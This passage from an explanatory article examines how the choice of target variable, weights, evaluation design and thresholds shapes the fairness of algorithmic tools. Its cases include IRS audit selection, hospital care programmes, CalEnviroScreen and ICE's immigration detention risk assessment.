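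The choice of target explains only part of the racial gap in audit rates. The gap would be 1.08 percentage points if the IRS could identify credit overclaims perfectly, but it is 1.75 with predicted overclaims and was 1.96 in reality. So flawed prediction probably added to the effect of the target. One likely reason is that the IRS has more difficulty confirming that a Black father is entitled to claim his child. The birth records it uses to check family relationships lacked the father's social security number for 54% of Black claimants with children and 37% of others. In the simulation, when the researchers removed six features strongly associated with race, the model found about as much overclaiming as before, with a much smaller racial gap.

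### Likely errors or large errors?

Once the IRS has decided what to look for, it could rank returns by how likely they are to contain an error or by how large it expects the error to be. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of a $500 error and another has a 30% chance of a $10,000 error. The expected error is 0.9 × $500 = $450 on the first and 0.3 × $10,000 = $3,000 on the second. An agency that wants to avoid bothering honest people might choose the first, and one that wants revenue would choose the second.

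Elzayn and colleagues tested this by training models to predict whether a return was wrong by more than $100. Ranking returns by this likelihood selected relatively more Black claimants than ranking by dollars when the models predicted total underreporting, but relatively fewer when they predicted credit overclaims. Cut-offs other than $100 had no consistent effect, so neither type of ranking is fairer in general.

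The IRS has mostly judged its selection system by how likely the people it audits are to have broken the rules. Its main measure is the no-change rate, the share of audits that produce no additional revenue, and a low rate is supposed to show that it is selecting the right people. But *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a Government Accountability Office report, explains that the IRS also counts an audit as a "change" when it disallows a claim because the taxpayer didn't reply or sent too little evidence, and some of these taxpayers were entitled to the money.

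IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond to letters. People with low incomes may also be harder to reach because they move often. This is another proxy that differs between groups even when what it is meant to measure does not. If two groups are equally honest but one replies to fewer letters, the IRS will record more "changes" in that group. Because the IRS also uses past results to plan future audits, it could select more people who are unlikely to reply and count their failure to reply as a successful audit.

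### The case for auditing credits

The IRS has reasons to concentrate on credits. Official estimates put improper payments at around 25% of EITC spending, and the government lists the EITC and two other refundable credits as high-priority programmes for this problem. In 1997 the Clinton administration and House Republicans also agreed to preserve funding for the credit in exchange for stricter enforcement. About two thirds of EITC audits take place before the refund goes out, so the IRS can withhold the money instead of having to recover it.

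Credit audits are also cheap. The IRS spends an average of $23.09 on staff time to audit an EITC return without substantial business income, and $369.70 to audit one with such income. A letter asking for proof that a child lives at a certain address takes little work, while auditing business accounts takes more hours and a better-trained examiner. If the IRS switched its target to total underreporting and kept the same number of audits, the share with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and its costs would rise roughly tenfold.

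Federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments, so the IRS must carry out some research audits of EITC returns. But the law does not specify how many ordinary audits should focus on credits, which weakens the argument from legal duty.

Cost is a better argument for the credit prediction model, but it isn't conclusive either. Returns selected by the total underreporting model had an average of $10,164 in underreporting, about $4,200 more than the $5,952 for the credit prediction model, and each audit took roughly $300 more in staff time. When the researchers subtracted audit costs before ranking the returns, the racial pattern was much the same. However, the underreporting figures are what auditors would find before appeals and unpaid debts, and an agency with a fixed number of examiners might have to do fewer audits if it used this model. When the simulation kept business audits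 at their existing share, the total underreporting model selected more Black claimants than before, but still fewer than the credit prediction model or the IRS did.

Targeting overclaimed credits involves no proxy error if the IRS aims to stop them, but they are a poor proxy if it aims to collect unpaid tax. Elzayn and colleagues treat the choice of target as a policy decision, and suggest that policymakers who want to reduce the gap should move at least partly towards targeting total underreporting. They do not claim to have found the best audit policy, which would also have to account for deterrence and the burden on honest taxpayers.

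### How far to trust the tax study

The finding that Black taxpayers are audited more often is well supported. Similar gaps appear in other tax years from 2010 to 2018 and with other ways of inferring race, and voter records from six more states support the study's assumptions. How much the EITC contributes is less certain. Differences in audit rates among EITC claimants account for 70% to 73% of the overall gap in the preferred calculation, but 32% to 83% under other reasonable methods.

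The researchers' explanation for the gap relies on models they built themselves from largely the same information as the real selection system, because confidentiality rules prevented them from describing that system in detail. There are good reasons to think the models resemble it. Public documents describe the main EITC audit programme as a search for people who are ineligible for credits, and the credit model produced nearly the same racial gap as the IRS. The simulation also assumes that the research audits found the true amounts. Even intensive audits miss some hidden income, though the known problems are concentrated among the rich. The study divides people only into Black and non-Black, so the comparison group includes Hispanic taxpayers, for example.

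### What the IRS changed

The head of the IRS acknowledged the racial disparities in 2023. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, reviews the agency's response. In 2024, the IRS largely replaced its scoring model for EITC returns with a new one, but ran it within the same selection system. The agency also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing parental records. The records improved considerably for mothers, but many fathers were still missing, more often Black and Hispanic fathers than white ones.

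The IRS also planned two pilot studies. The first uses machine learning to find people who are ineligible for refundable credits. It keeps the old target but is meant to predict it more accurately, so it could reduce the part of the gap that comes from prediction errors. The IRS expected to start it in fiscal year 2025 and have results about a year later.

The second pilot, which began in August 2024, changes the target to incorrect business expenses on returns that claim the EITC or other refundable credits. It is partly a test of the finding by Elzayn and colleagues that more complex audits would raise more revenue and reduce the disparity. The IRS expected preliminary results in June 2025 at the earliest. The pilot checks only expenses, and only by post. Elzayn and colleagues noted that deductions are easier to check by post than unreported income, so the pilot is cheaper than a full change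 of target but may miss many of the contractors who hide the most income.

The IRS also cut the number of EITC audits. The division that handles most of them started 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in 2024, a fall of 53%. Over the same period, its other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107.

In May 2025 TIGTA reported that the IRS had not defined how it would measure success in reducing the disparity. The IRS said it would compare future results with the gaps in earlier studies, but it had set no goal. This omission is serious because different measures could give different answers about whether the disparity had shrunk. If the IRS had cut the 2014 audit rates by 53% for everyone, the rate for Black claimants would have fallen from 3.00% to 1.41% and the rate for others from 1.04% to 0.49%. The gap would have shrunk from 1.96 percentage points to 0.92, but Black claimants would still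 have been 2.9 times as likely as others to be audited.

IRS officials told TIGTA that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, regardless of their demographics. TIGTA replied that it was unclear how the agency would measure noncompliance by race. The IRS would also have to say which kind of noncompliance it meant, since it could meet this standard for overclaimed credits and fail it for total underreporting. The IRS agreed to adopt an annual process for monitoring the demographics of the people it selects.

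## What follows when several targets are equally defensible?

Whether the IRS treats equally noncompliant taxpayers alike can depend on how noncompliance is defined. Many common fairness measures have this weakness, because they compare people with the same value of the target variable. When two targets are equally defensible, the same decisions by a tool can be fair by one and unfair by the other.

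### One set of decisions, two verdicts

Equal opportunity is a fairness measure that requires a tool to select the same share of positives in each group. Positives are the people for whom the target variable, *T*, is 1. If *S* = 1 means that the tool selects someone, equal opportunity between groups X and Y requires

P(*S* = 1 | *T* = 1, group X) = P(*S* = 1 | *T* = 1, group Y).

Suppose a hospital uses a tool to select 40 of the 100 patients in each group for extra care. Target 1 is high spending next year and target 2 is serious illness.

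| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Patients selected | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Positives selected, target 1 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Positives selected, target 2 | 32 of 40 (80%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The same decisions satisfy equal opportunity exactly under target 1 but leave a gap of 40 percentage points under target 2, where a seriously ill patient in group Y is half as likely to be selected as one in group X.

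Comparing false positives as well doesn't help. Under target 1, the tool selects 10 of the 50 non-positives in each group. Under target 2, it selects 8 of 60 in group X (13%) and 24 of 60 in group Y (40%).

The hospital might be able to satisfy equal opportunity under both targets. If it kept its decisions for group X, it would need to select 30 target 1 positives and 32 target 2 positives in group Y. It has only 40 places for that group, so at least 22 would have to go to patients who are positive under both targets. Group Y may not have that many, or the tool may not be able to find them.

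Comparing selection rates avoids the problem because they are calculated without using the target. Both groups have a selection rate of 40% whichever target is right, but that figure doesn't measure whether the places went to the right people. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) still chose to study selection rates in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, because they saw no clear way to weigh a high false positive rate for one target against a low one for another when the correct target is in doubt.

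### Scoring people on several targets at once

Models with the same overall accuracy can make conflicting predictions for specific inputs, a problem called predictive multiplicity (*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, 2025). Earlier research studied this problem in models that all predict the same target. Watson-Daniels and colleagues extended the idea to the choice of target. They reasoned that an institution with a limited number of places wants a good way to rank people, and that models of different targets may be similarly useful for that.

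They also argued that if each target has merit, so does a mixture of them. Some agencies already use mixtures. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, which helps decide which homeless people get housing services, adds up three predictions for the following year: whether the person will need inpatient mental health care, go to jail, or visit an emergency room at least four times.

Suppose there are *K* targets, and *ŷ*ₖ(*x*) is the prediction of target *k* for a person with features *x*, converted to a common scale. The index model gives that person the score

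*s*(*x*) = *α*₁*ŷ*₁(*x*) + *α*₂*ŷ*₂(*x*) + … + *α*ₖ*ŷ*ₖ(*x*), with *k* = *K* in the last term.

The weights *α* cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Putting all the weight on one target gives a single-target model. If the budget covers *κ* people, the institution selects the *κ* people with the highest scores. Top(*i*, *α*) is 1 if person *i* is selected under weights *α*, and 0 otherwise.

A case is ambiguous if there are two permitted sets of weights, *α* and *α*′, for which Top(*i*, *α*) ≠ Top(*i*, *α*′). All other cases are stable. A person is stably selected if Top(*i*, *α*) = 1 for every permitted *α*, and stably unselected if it is always 0. Multi-target ambiguity is the share of people whose cases are ambiguous.

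In this invented example, five patients compete for two places.

| Patient | Predicted cost (0–100) | Predicted illness (0–100) | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 92.5 |
| B | 85 | 40 | 62.5 |
| C | 45 | 80 | 62.5 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| E | 20 | 15 | 17.5 |

Patient A gets a place whatever the weights, and E never does. The second place goes to B if only cost counts and to C if only illness counts. Neither target alone would select D, but D gets the place when the weight on illness is between about 0.33 and 0.71. The outcome depends on the weights for three of the five patients, so multi-target ambiguity is 60%.

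The 60% figure for multi-target ambiguity includes every patient whose outcome could change under some weighting, however unusual. Any one change of weights moves a single place from one patient to another, so it would not alter the outcome for 60% of the patients.

Patient D also shows why comparing the lists that each target produces is not enough. Watson-Daniels and colleagues used an optimisation program to find each person's best and worst possible rank across all the weights. A person is ambiguous if their best rank earns a place and their worst rank does not.

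The conversion to a common scale is another framing choice. If the cost scores are more spread out than the illness scores, "equal weights" will give cost more influence over the ranking.

### What the weights change in the health data

Watson-Daniels and colleagues applied their method to data from the hospital where ranking patients by predicted costs had placed Black patients too low. They used the same three targets as Obermeyer and colleagues (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic illnesses) and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

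As in the original study, the choice of target had little effect on the share of each outcome these patients accounted for, which differed by less than 5 percentage points between models. But the proportion of these patients who were Black differed by more than 10 percentage points.

The researchers then used one part of the data to find the weights that selected the most Black patients, and tested those weights on another part. The best index put 5% of the weight on total costs, none on avoidable costs and 95% on chronic illnesses, and it still predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. Since almost all the weight was on illness, mixing the targets probably gave the hospital little benefit over predicting illness alone.

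Mixing targets can matter more in other data. In a partly artificial example, the researchers made most members of a protected group middle-aged. One target favoured young patients and the other favoured old ones, so neither selected many members of the group. A weighted average of the two selected more middle-aged patients, much as equal weights select patient D.

The choice of target also affected more people than the choice between nearly equally accurate models of one target. Ambiguity was nearly 5% across the three targets, compared with slightly above 2% among models of total costs and just above 1% among models of chronic illnesses.

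The paper defines these percentages with different denominators. The figure for several targets is a share of all patients, while the figure for one target is the share of patients on the original list who could lose their places. Because only a small fraction of patients are on the list, using the same denominator for both would probably widen the difference.

When the hospital selected the top 10% of patients, more than half of them were stable, meaning they would get a place however it weighted the targets. The stable share grew quickly as the number of places increased, so the choice of weights matters more in a very selective programme. Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest that an institution with few stable cases should think harder about which model to use, or whether to use one at all. A stable decision can still be wrong. If all three targets miss illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed,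 a patient with such an illness may be left out whatever the weights.

The results come from one hospital's confidential records and a semi-synthetic version designed to resemble them. The models were all linear, and the ambiguity calculations used only some of the patients and features. The targets also overlap, since avoidable costs are part of total costs. Less similar targets might produce more ambiguity.

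A more basic objection to the 5% figure is that it assumes every weighting is acceptable, including one that puts all the weight on costs. Someone who thinks the earlier findings discredited costs as a target would exclude that weighting, and might find fewer ambiguous cases. The method measures how much depends on a disagreement about targets, but people have to decide which targets to include.

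### More flexible models, same target

Linear models might understate how much equally accurate models of one target can disagree, because they can fit the data in fewer ways than a neural network can. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same health data to test more flexible models. They defined a qualified patient in three ways, as someone who would have at least one, two or three chronic illnesses the following year. They ran 250 simulations of 1,000 patients each for every combination of definition and budget.

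The researchers generated many models of nearly equal accuracy, for example by training neural networks on different samples of the data. Two lists from these models gave the same outcome to about 95% of patients. Depending on how they generated the models, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients did not appear on any list.

Jain and colleagues compared these lists with all possible lists that had the same number of qualified patients. For example, if 50 of 100 people are qualified and 21 of 25 places go to qualified people, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible lists. In the health data, two random lists with the same number of qualified patients agreed on about 75% of patients.

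Even on the most favourable list from the models, the selected Black patients had about 1.2 times as many active chronic illnesses as the selected white patients, which suggests they had to be sicker to get a place. Among all equally successful lists, the researchers found one with a ratio of about 0.9.

A hospital could not have chosen that list, because it would have needed to know in advance who would become ill. The comparison shows what might be possible with better information. But the 95% agreement supports the earlier finding from linear models that a hospital will mostly select the same people if it changes its model but keeps its target.

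### A public index with money attached

California uses a screening tool called CalEnviroScreen to identify disadvantaged neighbourhoods and guide hundreds of millions of dollars of public funding a year. The tool is a weighted index of neighbourhood conditions, so the state has to decide what counts as disadvantage and how much weight to give each part of it.

Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool*, estimated that designation increased a neighbourhood's funding by 104% (uncertainty range 62% to 145%). The increase came to about $2.08 billion over four years. *Potential for Allocative Harm in an Environmental Justice Data Tool*, an account of the same research, reports that 16% of census tracts could change designation under other modelling choices.

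The 16% is not directly comparable with the nearly 5% in the health data, because the two studies varied different things, but it does show that the problem also occurs outside simulations. Huynh told the news site Piedmont Exedra that model developers "are implicitly deciding who gets funding and who doesn't", even if they do not feel they have any personal biases. The researchers also found that the tool could be manipulated, and recommended accountability mechanisms to prevent misuse.

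### Running every reasonable analysis

An institution makes many choices besides the target. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) explains that even with a fixed question, analysts have to decide which cases to exclude, how to handle missing data and which model to use. In a multiverse analysis, they run every reasonable combination of these choices and report the spread of results. Psychologists introduced the method after many published findings in their field failed to replicate.

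Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied the method to machine learning fairness. They used American census data to predict whether people on low incomes had public health insurance. They listed nine design decisions, including whether to give the model people's race, how to group ages and incomes, and where to set the threshold. Each decision had two to five options, giving 61,440 combinations, and they calculated a fairness score for each combination.

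Their score was the equalised odds difference between racial groups. This is the larger of two gaps, the largest gap between any two groups in the share of positives selected and the largest gap in the share of non-positives selected. A score of 0 means no gap and 1 is the worst possible. The hospital in the two-target example would score 0 under target 1 and 0.4 under target 2.

The fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. They were only weakly correlated (0.149) with F1, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The effect of each decision also depended on the others. One strict threshold gave the least fair results when the researchers balanced the training and test data by insurance status, but the fairest results on average when they divided the data in other ways. A team that tested one decision at a time could have missed this interaction.

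Simson and colleagues then left each model and its predictions unchanged and varied only the evaluation. Each evaluation compared racial groups separately or combined all minorities, kept or dropped the smallest groups, and tested the model on one of seven populations, such as everyone in the test data or only people in Los Angeles. That made 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 evaluations. For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical spread scored 0.638 in the original evaluation and a perfect 0 in another.

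Combining minorities into one group can hide a small group that the model treats badly, because larger groups dominate the average. But some of the spread is probably noise, because the smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data. If a group has one person with a positive label in the test population, the model selects either 0% or 100% of its positives, which can push the score close to 1. The results are good evidence that an unscrupulous analyst could change the score, but weaker evidence that the models treated whole groups so differently.

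The study covered one prediction task and held the target fixed, so it does not show how much the spread would grow if analysts also varied the target. Testing this need not take too much computation, because a random 1% of the results was enough for Simson and colleagues to identify the most important decisions.

Many fairness verdicts stay the same after small technical changes. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, changed the numerical precision of the calculations while keeping the model, data and threshold fixed. When they changed only the arithmetic and not the stored model, some individual decisions changed, but none of the pass-or-fail verdicts in their main tests did.

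Larger changes in configuration sometimes did alter an audit's verdict. In one test, a language model classified people as employed or not, and the audit allowed a gap of at most 5 percentage points between the selection rates for men and women. The gap was 5.67 points with high-precision arithmetic and 4.17 points with a faster, less precise configuration, so the verdict changed from fail to pass.

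The faster configuration had also selected 54% of people instead of 45%. When the researchers made it select the same number as before, it failed the selection-rate test again. Whenever a configuration changed a pass-or-fail verdict at the original thresholds, the limit already fell within the margin of sampling error. Zhang and Chu recommend that auditors declare the configurations in advance and report the range of verdicts.

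### Which options are reasonable?

The spread of results in a multiverse analysis depends on which options the analyst includes. Adding an absurd target can make a sound result look fragile, and omitting an inconvenient one can hide that a result is fragile.

*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) argues that analysts must explain why they treat certain options as equally defensible. Its example is a study of text analysis that used only the language model DeepSeek-V3 because it had a slightly higher F1 score than the alternatives. The paper treats the other algorithms as equally defensible, partly because F1 does not show which cases an algorithm gets wrong, and those errors could bias the later analysis. It concedes that others may object to its reasons, which they can do only if analysts state them.

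Statistics can sometimes help show that a model is not doing what its developers intended. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, warns that testing a model on a single proxy can be misleading and proposes a test that uses several. For example, a university might accept both grades and later employment as proxies for a student's success, but not want its admissions model to predict race. Let *L*ₖ be the model's average error in predicting acceptable target *k*, and *L*ᵣ its average error in predicting race, after adjusting the predictions to suit each outcome. The model meets the test's standard only if *L*ᵣ > *L*ₖ for every *k*.

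In Coston's admissions example, the test established this for gender but not for race. Failing the test is not conclusive, because the test can miss a real difference, but it is a reason to re-examine the choice of target and the data.

Passing the test does not prove that the acceptable targets are good ones. A model of healthcare costs would probably pass, since it predicts costs much better than it predicts race, but it could still underestimate the needs of Black patients. Coston recommends using the test alongside other validity checks.

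### Fairness hacking

When fairness can be measured in many ways, someone can try several and report only the one that gives the answer they want. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until a result becomes statistically significant. A company might want to find no significant difference between groups, while its critic might want to find one.

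One form of fairness hacking is to test a model on many personal attributes and report only some of the results. Meding and Hagendorff tested a model of healthcare use on 134 attributes from an American medical survey. If a model has no bias and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 134 tests will produce about seven false alarms on average. An analyst could report only those seven, or hide a real problem by reporting only attributes that show no gap.

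The usual remedy for running many tests is to make each one stricter, but a company could abuse this. The equal opportunity gap for race was 12.1 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After a correction for 134 tests, the interval included zero, so the gap was no longer statistically significant. A company could weaken the evidence of a racial gap by testing more than a hundred attributes that nobody had asked about. Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing the attributes before looking at the results.

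An analyst can also keep the same attribute and switch between fairness measures. For race in the medical survey, four of 12 measures indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against Black people. Correcting for multiple tests cannot resolve this disagreement, because they measure different things. Meding and Hagendorff instead recommend that analysts justify their choice of measure in advance and explain why they dismissed any others they report.

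Meding and Hagendorff illustrate the problem with a 2016 dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were more likely than white people to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that people with the same score had roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever their race. Both could be right because Black and white defendants reoffended at different overall rates. Meding and Hagendorff do not claim that either side deliberately hacked the result, and the dispute may be better evidence of a real disagreement about fairness than of hacking.

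Simson and colleagues show that an analyst can get a more favorable fairness result by changing only which people are included in the test, while keeping the same attribute and fairness measure. Changing the target is another way to do this. If the maker of the hospital's tool calculated equal opportunity under both targets and published only the first result, it could truthfully report a gap of zero.

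An analyst can also choose between a ratio and a difference. The two could lead to different conclusions about the IRS's progress, and they can diverge even more when resources are scarce. Moon and Guha (2026) prove in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that under a strict ranking, the relative gap between groups can grow without limit as the budget shrinks. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people. A programme with 21 places selects 20 people from the first group and one from the second, and a programme with 900 places selects 500 and 400. The smaller programme has a ratio of 20 to 1 but a gap of only 1.9 percentage points, while the larger has a ratio of 1.25 to 1 and a gap of 10 points. An agency could make either programme look like the fairer one by choosing which measure to report.

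These studies show that fairness hacking is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens. Simson and colleagues based the options they examined on common practices in published machine learning research, including the exclusion of minority groups, but chose not to name individual papers. Researchers may also make a misleading choice out of habit, without intending to mislead.

### Reducing a disparity or hiding it

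The same freedom can help people who are losing out. Watson-Daniels and colleagues used it to find weights that would give more places to Black patients. If the hospital adopted those weights, different people would get care, whereas an analyst who changes only the evaluation of a finished model improves its score without changing any decisions.

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for a fairer model at Upstart, an American consumer lender. In 2020 Upstart agreed to an investigation with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the law firm Relman Colfax. The investigators found a legally relevant difference between the rates at which the model selected Black and white applicants. They then trained models on different combinations of features and found one with a smaller disparity but somewhat worse performance.

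The search took so long that Upstart updated its model before the investigation ended. The search covered only the choice of features, and Black and colleagues suggest that investigators might have found an acceptable alternative more efficiently if they could have looked for sources of bias in the whole design. In their survey of fairness research, they found that most work focused on statistical modelling and too little on formulating the problem, which includes choosing the target.

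A change in decisions can still be cosmetic. A hospital could increase the proportion of Black patients in its programme by choosing healthier Black patients over sicker ones. Its selection rates would look better, but the patients who most needed care would not get it. The hospital should check how sick the selected patients are, as well as how many come from each group. It should also repeat the check on new patients, because a model that is less discriminatory in the data used to choose it may be more discriminatory in practice, as Jain and colleagues note.

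## How can an institution change a tool's advice without new evidence?

Once an institution has a model or a scoring rule, it still has to set the thresholds, decide how many points each fact is worth and choose which recommendations the tool can give. If the tool is a language model, the institution also has to word the prompt. Changing any of these settings can change the tool's advice about a person, even if nobody has learned anything new about them.

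### Where to put the threshold

A threshold trades off needless flags against missed cases, and this trade-off can be written as a rule. Suppose a tool estimates that someone has a probability *p* of being positive, for example of missing a court hearing. Flagging someone who would have attended is a false alarm, with a loss of *F*. Failing to flag someone who then doesn't attend is a miss, with a loss of *M*. Correct decisions have no loss.

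If the institution flags the person, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *pM*. It should therefore flag the person when

(1 − *p*)*F* ≤ *pM*.

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* ≤ *p*(*F* + *M*), and dividing by *F* + *M* gives the rule

*p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1.

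Suppose a tool correctly gives 700 people a probability of 5%, 200 people 20% and 100 people 60%. The institution flags 100 people if it sets the threshold at 50%, and 300 if it sets it at 10%. The lower threshold reduces the misses from 75 to 35 but increases the false alarms from 40 to 200. It is better if a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, because the weighted total of errors is 515 instead of 715, but worse if they count equally, because the total is 235 instead of 115.

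By the same rule, a threshold of *t* implies that a miss is (1 − *t*) / *t* times as bad as a false alarm. Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 for Smart Check would therefore imply that a missed case is about 0.8 times as bad as a needless investigation. But this is true only if the scores are accurate probabilities, and Smart Check's were probably too high for ordinary applicants.

Many tools produce points instead of probabilities. If an agency calls nine points "high risk", nobody can work out how the agency weighs false positives against false negatives without knowing how often people with nine points turn out to be positive.

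### A tool meant to limit detention

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports immigrants, uses points like these in its Risk Classification Assessment (RCA). The law requires ICE to detain some of the people it arrests, such as those with certain criminal convictions. ICE can detain the others, release them, or set a bond, a sum they must pay to leave custody.

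The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, developed the RCA in 2011. According to *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020), officials promised that detention would depend on danger and flight risk, that decisions would be more consistent across ICE's 24 field offices, and that fewer vulnerable people would be locked up. Immigrants' advocates hoped the RCA would reduce detention. By the end of January 2013, ICE was using it nationwide, for 350,000 to 450,000 people a year.

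An ICE officer first records any special vulnerability, such as a serious illness, a pregnancy or sole responsibility for a child. The software then checks whether the law requires detention and calculates two scores. The public safety score adds points for things like criminal charges, convictions and gang ties. The flight risk score adds points for warning signs and subtracts them for ties to the community. In the first version, having no stable address added two points, having a US citizen spouse or child subtracted two, and having a lawyer subtracted one.

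The software converts each score to low, medium or high and looks up the combination in a grid. At first it could recommend release, detention with a bond or detention without one, or it could refer the case to a supervisor without a recommendation. A supervisor always made the final decision, and had to explain it in writing if it departed from the tool's recommendation, but not if the tool had made none.

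The initial decision matters a great deal because people in detention have to request a review by an immigration judge, often without a lawyer, and may wait weeks for it.

### Getting hold of the rules

ICE did not show the results to the people it assessed, their lawyers or the immigration judges. Evans, Koulish and three colleagues filed five requests under the Freedom of Information Act in autumn 2014. DHS replied that it had no records describing how the tool calculated risk, although it had already described the tool to Congress and the press.

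The researchers appealed, found lawyers who would work for free, and sued in February 2016. They signed a settlement on 19 January 2017, the day before Donald Trump became president, because they feared a new administration would reopen the negotiations. Even then they had to press DHS to hand over everything it had agreed to. They eventually received more than 1,700 pages of rules, training materials and memos, along with summary results for 1.4 million assessments.

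Evans and Koulish also asked for the data behind the choice of factors and weights but received none. The tool's designers said they had used industry-standard methods. The researchers found no sign that ICE had ever adjusted the points after checking who fled or committed crimes.

### Same facts, different points

ICE used 19 versions of the tool between 2012 and 2016, and made the largest changes in January 2014 and February 2015, under President Obama. The table shows some of the recommendations for people whom ICE was free to release and who had no special vulnerability.

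| Rating | From 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low danger, low flight risk | Release | Release | Release |
| Low danger, medium flight risk | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Low danger, high flight risk | Detain, with bond | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium danger, medium flight risk | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, no bond |
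| High danger, low flight risk | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond | Detain, no bond |

ICE also changed the points and thresholds that determined these ratings. In 2012, a recent conviction for possessing drugs was worth two points, and anyone with up to four points counted as a low danger. In January 2014, ICE raised the conviction to four points (except for marijuana) and lowered the limit for "low" to three. Either change alone would have left a person with one such conviction in the low category, but together they moved that person to medium.

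The tool assigned seven points to suspected gang membership in 2012, five in 2014 and nine in 2015. The thresholds also changed, so the resulting rating was medium in 2012 and 2014 but high in 2015. An officer could base the suspicion on a tattoo or an untested informant, and from 2015 the suspicion alone was enough for the tool to recommend detention without bond.

Some of the changes were lenient. The 2014 version gave more credit for family and property, and reduced the points for petty theft. The 2015 version stopped counting most traffic offences, two of which had previously been enough for someone to be rated a medium danger.

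The flight risk score changed most in February 2015, after Obama announced new priorities for deportation. People who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now received 14 points, and a score of nine or more was "high". Ties to the community could subtract at most six points. Previous attempts to avoid deportation no longer counted. Evans and Koulish object that a recent arrival may be a priority for deportation without being likely to abscond. A government may be entitled to detain recent arrivals for other reasons, but a supervisor who saw "high flight risk" could easily have read a policy priority as a prediction that the person would abscond.

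Evans and Koulish make a less convincing argument about drunk driving. For the decision to detain, the tool gave drunk driving seven points, as many as murder, but it scored it as a minor offence when recommending how secure a person's detention should be. Evans and Koulish take this as an admission that the first score was inflated. The scores could instead differ because a drunk driver is dangerous on the road but not in a cell.

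They also found an apparent coding error. The software treated people who had violated a protection order as if the law required their detention, which it does not. ICE could correct this error by checking the statute, but no statute specifies how many points to assign for a tattoo.

### Removing "release"

On 5 June 2017 ICE stopped the tool from recommending release to anyone. DHS said it made the change to align ICE's processes with President Trump's executive order on border security, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing people while their cases are pending. In its explanation, DHS cited no new evidence about who flees or commits crimes.

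After the change, the tool still rated some people as low risk but stopped recommending their release. In *Declaration of David Hausman*, prepared for the civil rights groups suing ICE's New York office, Hausman (2020) analysed 20,433 of the office's decisions. Among people rated low for both danger and flight risk, the tool recommended release in 599 of 874 cases before the change and in none of 322 afterwards.

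The share of these low-risk people whom ICE detained without bond rose from 53% to 96%. Hausman, who had until recently been a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told the court that the tool's changed recommendations had caused the change in decisions. However, his yearly figures complicate that explanation.

| Year | All New York cases | Detained without bond | Detained without bond, low-risk people only |
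|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5,159 | 60% | 44% |
| 2014 | 3,920 | 60% | 35% |
| 2015 | 1,926 | 92% | 76% |
| 2016 | 1,524 | 94% | 58% |
| 2017 | 2,969 | 97% | 85% |
| 2018 | 3,288 | 99% | 97% |
| 2019 (to September) | 1,647 | 98% | 96% |

Most of the overall rise came in 2015, two years before the tool stopped recommending release. The tool stopped recommending bonds in February 2015, which probably contributed. But it had never recommended bonds for people with two low ratings, and the number of bonds officers set for them also fell, from 36 in 2014 to one in 2015. The number of cases also halved, so ICE may have been arresting a different mix of people. Yearly figures cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes.

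### What the sudden change makes it possible to measure

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, addressed this problem by comparing release rates just before and just after the change on 5 June 2017. People arrested just after that date were probably much like people arrested just before it, and the same officers were working under the same laws and the same president. If the release rate had been drifting downwards for other reasons, it would have been almost the same on both sides of the date, whereas an effect of the software would appear as a sudden jump. The method, called regression discontinuity in time, estimates the trend on each side of the date and measures the gap between the two trends at that date.

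The share of people whom ICE released, either outright or on bond, fell by about half, from around 10% to around 5%.

ICE made other changes to the tool on the same day. It cut the tool's referrals to supervisors by two thirds, so the tool now recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. It also altered the flight risk scores. Hausman could not separate the effects of the new scores and the new recommendations, so the estimate is best read as the effect of the whole update. The estimate would also wrongly include the effect of any separate order that ICE's managers issued that day.

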